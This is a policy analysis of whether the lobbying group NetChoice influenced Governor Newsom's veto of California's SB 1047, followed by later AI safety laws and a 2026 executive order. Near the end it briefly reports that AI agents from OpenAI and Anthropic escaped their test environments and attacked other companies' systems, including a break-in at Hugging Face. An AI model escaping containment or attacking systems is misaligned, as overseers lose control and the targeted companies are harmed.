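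Part of this dispute was about the shutdown requirement, which critics feared would force developers to build a kill switch into every copy of a model. Committee staff replied in June that a developer needed only to be able to shut down what it controlled. The draft at the time still left some doubt, because it applied this limit to derivatives but not to the covered model itself. The final text applied it to both, which resolved the objection.

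The objection about publishing model weights is harder to dismiss, because the bill would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk, including risk from their derivatives. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can watch for abuse, block users or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this for the copies people download, and fine-tuning can remove the safeguards. The same model could therefore have been legal to offer as a closed service but illegal to release for download.

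Supporters could fairly answer that this is the right result, since nobody should publish a model that becomes unreasonably dangerous once someone strips out its safeguards. Wiener told the committee that he wanted to foster open-source innovation, and the final bill reserved a seat for the open-source community on the Board of Frontier Models. If the largest models stayed well short of enabling critical harms, developers could have gone on publishing them after testing, but the critics were right that the bill would otherwise have kept some of them closed.

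## Whether NetChoice influenced the veto

NetChoice asked Newsom to veto the bill and he did, but that shows only that they agreed on the outcome. NetChoice influenced the decision only if it made the veto more likely. Even if they objected to the bill for the same reasons, Newsom could have reached his view without being persuaded by NetChoice.

Newsom would presumably have received the joint letter even if NetChoice had declined to sign it, because Chamber of Progress was probably its main author and handled its release. NetChoice's influence through the letter was therefore limited to whatever an eighth signature added to the other seven. Its lobbyists may also have spoken privately to the governor's office, but no such conversation is on record.

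Comparing the joint letter with Newsom's veto message can still help. If Newsom had repeated an argument that appeared only in the letter, that would be strong evidence that it influenced him. Repeating an argument that many opponents were making is much weaker evidence, because he could have heard it from any of them or thought of it himself.

### The reasons Newsom gave

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected mainly to the bill's use of cost and computing power to decide which models to regulate. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even when it did something basic. He wanted rules that were based on evidence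 about where AI was heading and could keep pace with it.

| Argument in the joint letter | Newsom's position in the veto message |
|---|---|
| The law should deal with misuse, not development | Wanted rules to take account of how systems are used, but also wanted safety protocols |
| The harms are entirely theoretical | Disagreed |
| The bill would hurt innovation | Agreed in general terms |
| Nobody can determine an average cloud price | Did not mention it |
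| California should not follow Europe | Did not mention it |
| CalCompute has shrunk to a feasibility study | Did not mention it |

NetChoice's argument about cloud prices is the best test of its influence, because the veto requests from SIIA, CalChamber and NVCA did not raise it. Newsom could have used the argument when he criticised the bill's cost threshold, but he objected that the threshold measured the wrong thing and did not mention that the cost would be hard to calculate.

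Newsom and the signatories agreed less about misuse than they seem to have. The signatories wanted laws against people who misuse AI, whereas Newsom was concerned with where companies and institutions deploy it. A hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to treat first is not misusing it, but the setting is plainly high-risk. Newsom's approach also has something in common with the European Union's, which regulates AI according to risk, as Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California’s AI bill* (2024) noted. The signatories had warned him against following Europe.

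Newsom disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve", and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe. His call for "empirical evidence and science" may resemble the signatories' complaint about theoretical harms, but they took the lack of real cases as a reason to leave development alone. Newsom thought better evidence should shape the rules, and he wrote that developers' safety protocols "must be adopted".

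Newsom's point about smaller models is not in the joint letter, but it had appeared in the CalChamber coalition's letter of 6 September. CalChamber wrote that equating size with risk made the bill both too broad and too narrow, since cheaper and more efficient models could cause critical harms unchecked. *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post based on anonymous accounts from the bill's supporters, doubted that anyone held this view. At least 14 organisations had signed the letter containing it. NetChoice was not one of the 14, and none of them asked Newsom to regulate small models instead.

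The closest match to the wording of Newsom's veto message is in a letter from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. She wrote to Wiener on 7 August that she supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety" (House Science Committee, 2024). Newsom used the same eight words to describe the purpose of federal guidance then in preparation. Lofgren's letter was not addressed to him, and both may have borrowed the phrase from somewhere else, but nothing in the joint letter is as close to his wording.

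Newsom also pointed to the work of the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a federal body that was developing guidance on national security risks. SIIA and CalChamber had both recommended building on that work, but the joint letter does not mention the institute. Even where Newsom and the joint letter overlap, the idea may have come from members of Congress, because its signatories quoted the letter that Lofgren and seven colleagues had sent him on 15 August.

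Newsom's published reasons may not have been his real ones. The Astral Codex Ten post dismissed his explanation and attributed the veto to wealthy investors. His later conduct gives this suspicion some support, since a year later he signed SB 53, which also sorts developers by size, using computing power and revenue. One could reply that his 2024 objection was to "stringent standards" for large models, and that a size threshold matters less in a law with lighter duties. But if his stated reasons were partly a pretext, comparing texts reveals less about who persuaded him, and one has to look at who was pressuring him.

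### Pressure from other opponents

Newsom was wary of AI regulation before NetChoice signed anything opposing SB 1047. CalChamber quoted him warning at a UC Berkeley symposium earlier in 2024 that California could put itself in "a perilous position" if it over-regulated or chased "a shiny object". In 2023 he had vetoed a bill requiring human operators in heavy autonomous trucks, and he vetoed another version the day before he vetoed SB 1047 (Los Angeles Times).

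White and Korte (2024) wrote in the Politico article *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* that the veto was one of Newsom's least surprising decisions of the year. If they are right, the joint letter could have had little effect. For example, if the chance of a veto was already 85 percent when the letter arrived, the letter could have added at most 15 percentage points, and NetChoice's signature would account for some fraction of those.

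Newsom described the decision as more open. In September he told the Los Angeles Times that it depended on "who the last person on the call was" and how persuasive they were. Backstage at Dreamforce, a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he had listened to two AI leaders, whom the newspaper did not name, argue for and against signing. A governor has reasons to sound undecided while both sides are trying to persuade him, and at the same conference he warned that signing the wrong bills could damage California's competitiveness. But if late conversations mattered, NetChoice's letter from the end of August was badly timed, and the group is not known to have followed it up.

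Members of Congress had better access to Newsom. Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill* described their mid-August request for a veto as a rare intervention in state politics. A few days later, a photographer captured Lofgren sitting with Newsom at the Democratic National Convention (Roll Call). On 19 August, she and her colleague Anna Eshoo wrote to the Assembly speaker, Robert Rivas, and copied Newsom. Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) argued that the bill lacked an evidentiary basis and that controls on the physical tools needed to make weapons would work better, though they acknowledged that recent amendments had improved the bill. After the veto, Lofgren repeated in the House Science Committee's *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that rules should rest on "empirical data".

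Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, was close to Newsom and publicly called the bill ill-informed. White and Korte report that many saw her intervention as an attempt to weaken Wiener, a possible rival to her daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress. Pelosi denied this and told KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, that the matter had "nothing to do with elections". She praised the veto less than an hour after Newsom announced it.

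Companies and investors could also reach Newsom without NetChoice. Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, as did the investor Ron Conway, who had given more than $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against the 2021 recall. According to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, a highly critical commentary, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of Newsom, as a lobbyist. Kim-Mai Cutler, an investor active in San Francisco politics, told White and Korte she thought Newsom was unlikely to sign a bill with so much organised local opposition, especially from an industry whose fortunes strongly affect the state's income tax revenue.

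The bill also had support, so a veto was not inevitable. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that more than 125 people in the entertainment industry asked Newsom to sign it. Elon Musk also supported the bill. Astral Codex Ten cites a poll, worded jointly by supporters and opponents, in which Californians favoured the bill by 62 percent to 25. KQED reported that industry insiders on both sides lobbied the governor's office heavily.

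NetChoice does not appear in White and Korte's account of the veto. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reported that observers credited lobbying by technology and venture capital firms and opposition from prominent members of Congress, without singling out NetChoice. The Los Angeles Times mentioned NetChoice in its long article on Newsom's decisions, but only for opposing SB 976 and suing over a 2022 law on children's privacy. The reporters evidently knew of the organisation but did not connect it with SB 1047. Journalists can miss private lobbying, so these omissions do not prove that NetChoice had no influence on the veto.

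The lawsuit had also given Newsom a reason to dislike NetChoice. The newspaper reported that he was angry about it and complained directly to technology executives, which suggests he saw NetChoice as speaking for its members. Google and Meta could lobby him themselves, so if they persuaded him, their membership in NetChoice is not enough reason to credit it.

The Bay Area Council's signature on the joint letter probably influenced Newsom more than NetChoice's did. The council represents businesses in the region where he built his career, while NetChoice was a Washington association that was suing the state. White and Korte interviewed the council's head, Jim Wunderman, who thought the bill would have "put the brakes on" Newsom's efforts to advance AI in California.

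### NetChoice's other veto requests

Newsom did not usually do what NetChoice asked. In September 2024 he signed SB 976, although Bos had written to him that it violated the First Amendment. He also signed AB 2655, the election disinformation bill that NetChoice, SIIA and three other groups had asked him to veto. *A delicate balance*, by the law firm Linklaters, lists AB 2655 among that year's new AI laws.

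Of NetChoice's three known requests to Governor Gavin Newsom in 2024, he granted only the one on SB 1047. It was also the only one that prominent House Democrats and leading AI companies supported. Three cases are too few to prove anything, but the pattern fits the view that those allies mattered more than NetChoice did.

NetChoice did better in 2025, when Newsom vetoed three of the five bills in its September letter (SB 771, AB 1064 and SB 7). He signed the other two, AB 1043 and AB 56, which concerns warning labels for social media. NetChoice applauded the vetoes and predicted that the two new laws would not survive in court.

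Excluding SB 1047, because the reason for that veto is in dispute, Newsom granted three of NetChoice's seven veto requests, or 43 percent. He vetoed roughly one in seven of all bills in those two years. If each of NetChoice's requests had the same chance, he would grant three or more of the seven about 7 percent of the time, which might look like a sign of influence.

But the ordinary veto rate is the wrong comparison, because it includes many routine bills that nobody asks the governor to veto. NetChoice writes about contested bills, which are more likely to fail whether or not it writes. If Newsom vetoed a third of contested technology bills, he would veto three or more out of seven about 43 percent of the time, even if NetChoice had no influence. Nobody has measured the actual rate for contested bills, so the success of NetChoice's requests cannot show how much influence it has.

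The count is also unreliable. In its statement after the SB 1047 veto, SIIA welcomed Newsom's veto of AB 1949, a bill on minors' data that NetChoice had testified against in April. NetChoice is not known to have asked Newsom to veto that bill, but if it did, the count would change from three of seven to four of eight. Other requests may be missing as well, and five of the seven counted came in a single letter, so they are hardly independent tests.

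### After the veto

The Legislature could have overridden Newsom's veto with two thirds of the votes in each house, or 27 in the Senate and 54 in the Assembly. SB 1047 had received 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly. An override would also have been unusual.

Newsom promised new legislation instead. On the day of the veto, he announced that a group of researchers led by Fei-Fei Li, who had opposed SB 1047, would work on new safeguards (Fortune (2024)). The group published its report in June 2025. Newsom signed SB 53, which drew on the report, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

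SB 53 is narrower than SB 1047. It requires large developers to file safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments, and to report critical safety incidents. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that legislators had weakened SB 53 after industry lobbying and traded away provisions on safety and liability. SB 1047's opponents therefore kept some of what they had gained from the veto, although Newsom had not agreed to leave AI development unregulated.

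SB 53 was not among the five bills in NetChoice's letter of the same day, but this does not show that NetChoice found the narrower law acceptable. By the time NetChoice sent the letter that afternoon, Newsom may already have signed SB 53, which would have made it too late to request a veto. NetChoice may also have opposed the bill earlier by other means.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws. SB 813 sets up a framework for certifying independent organisations to assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, supported both. The Business Software Alliance opposed them because it feared a separate Californian regime (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)).

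Nine days later he went further. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) told the Government Operations Agency to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws by 16 November. The agency was to consider four measures in particular:

- placing independent verifiers inside large developers' laboratories;
- having outsiders verify the documents developers must file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for the most advanced models;
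- widening incident reports to include cases where developers lose control of an AI system.

Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that some of these measures had been in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed. The kill switch resembles the bill's full shutdown provision, and the bill also required independent audits. Kuang attributed Newsom's change of mind to public alarm over incidents in which AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and attacked other companies' systems.

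The agency's recommendations, released on 18 November, go further than SB 1047 in several ways. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing during both training and deployment, and a power for the state to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 1047 did not include that power. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

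Standards for every company would address Newsom's 2024 complaint about smaller models. They would also regulate development directly, which NetChoice and the other signatories had called the fundamental flaw of SB 1047. The proposals come from the agency whose discretion over covered models the signatories had warned Newsom about.

The veto did delay outside audits. SB 1047 would have required them every year starting in January 2026, six months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Under the order, the agency has until May 2027 just to publish its criteria for independent verifiers, and companies do not yet have to let verifiers in. The November proposals are still only recommendations. Newsom has suggested a special legislative session, but his term ends in January 2027, so his successor will probably decide whether to sign them into law.
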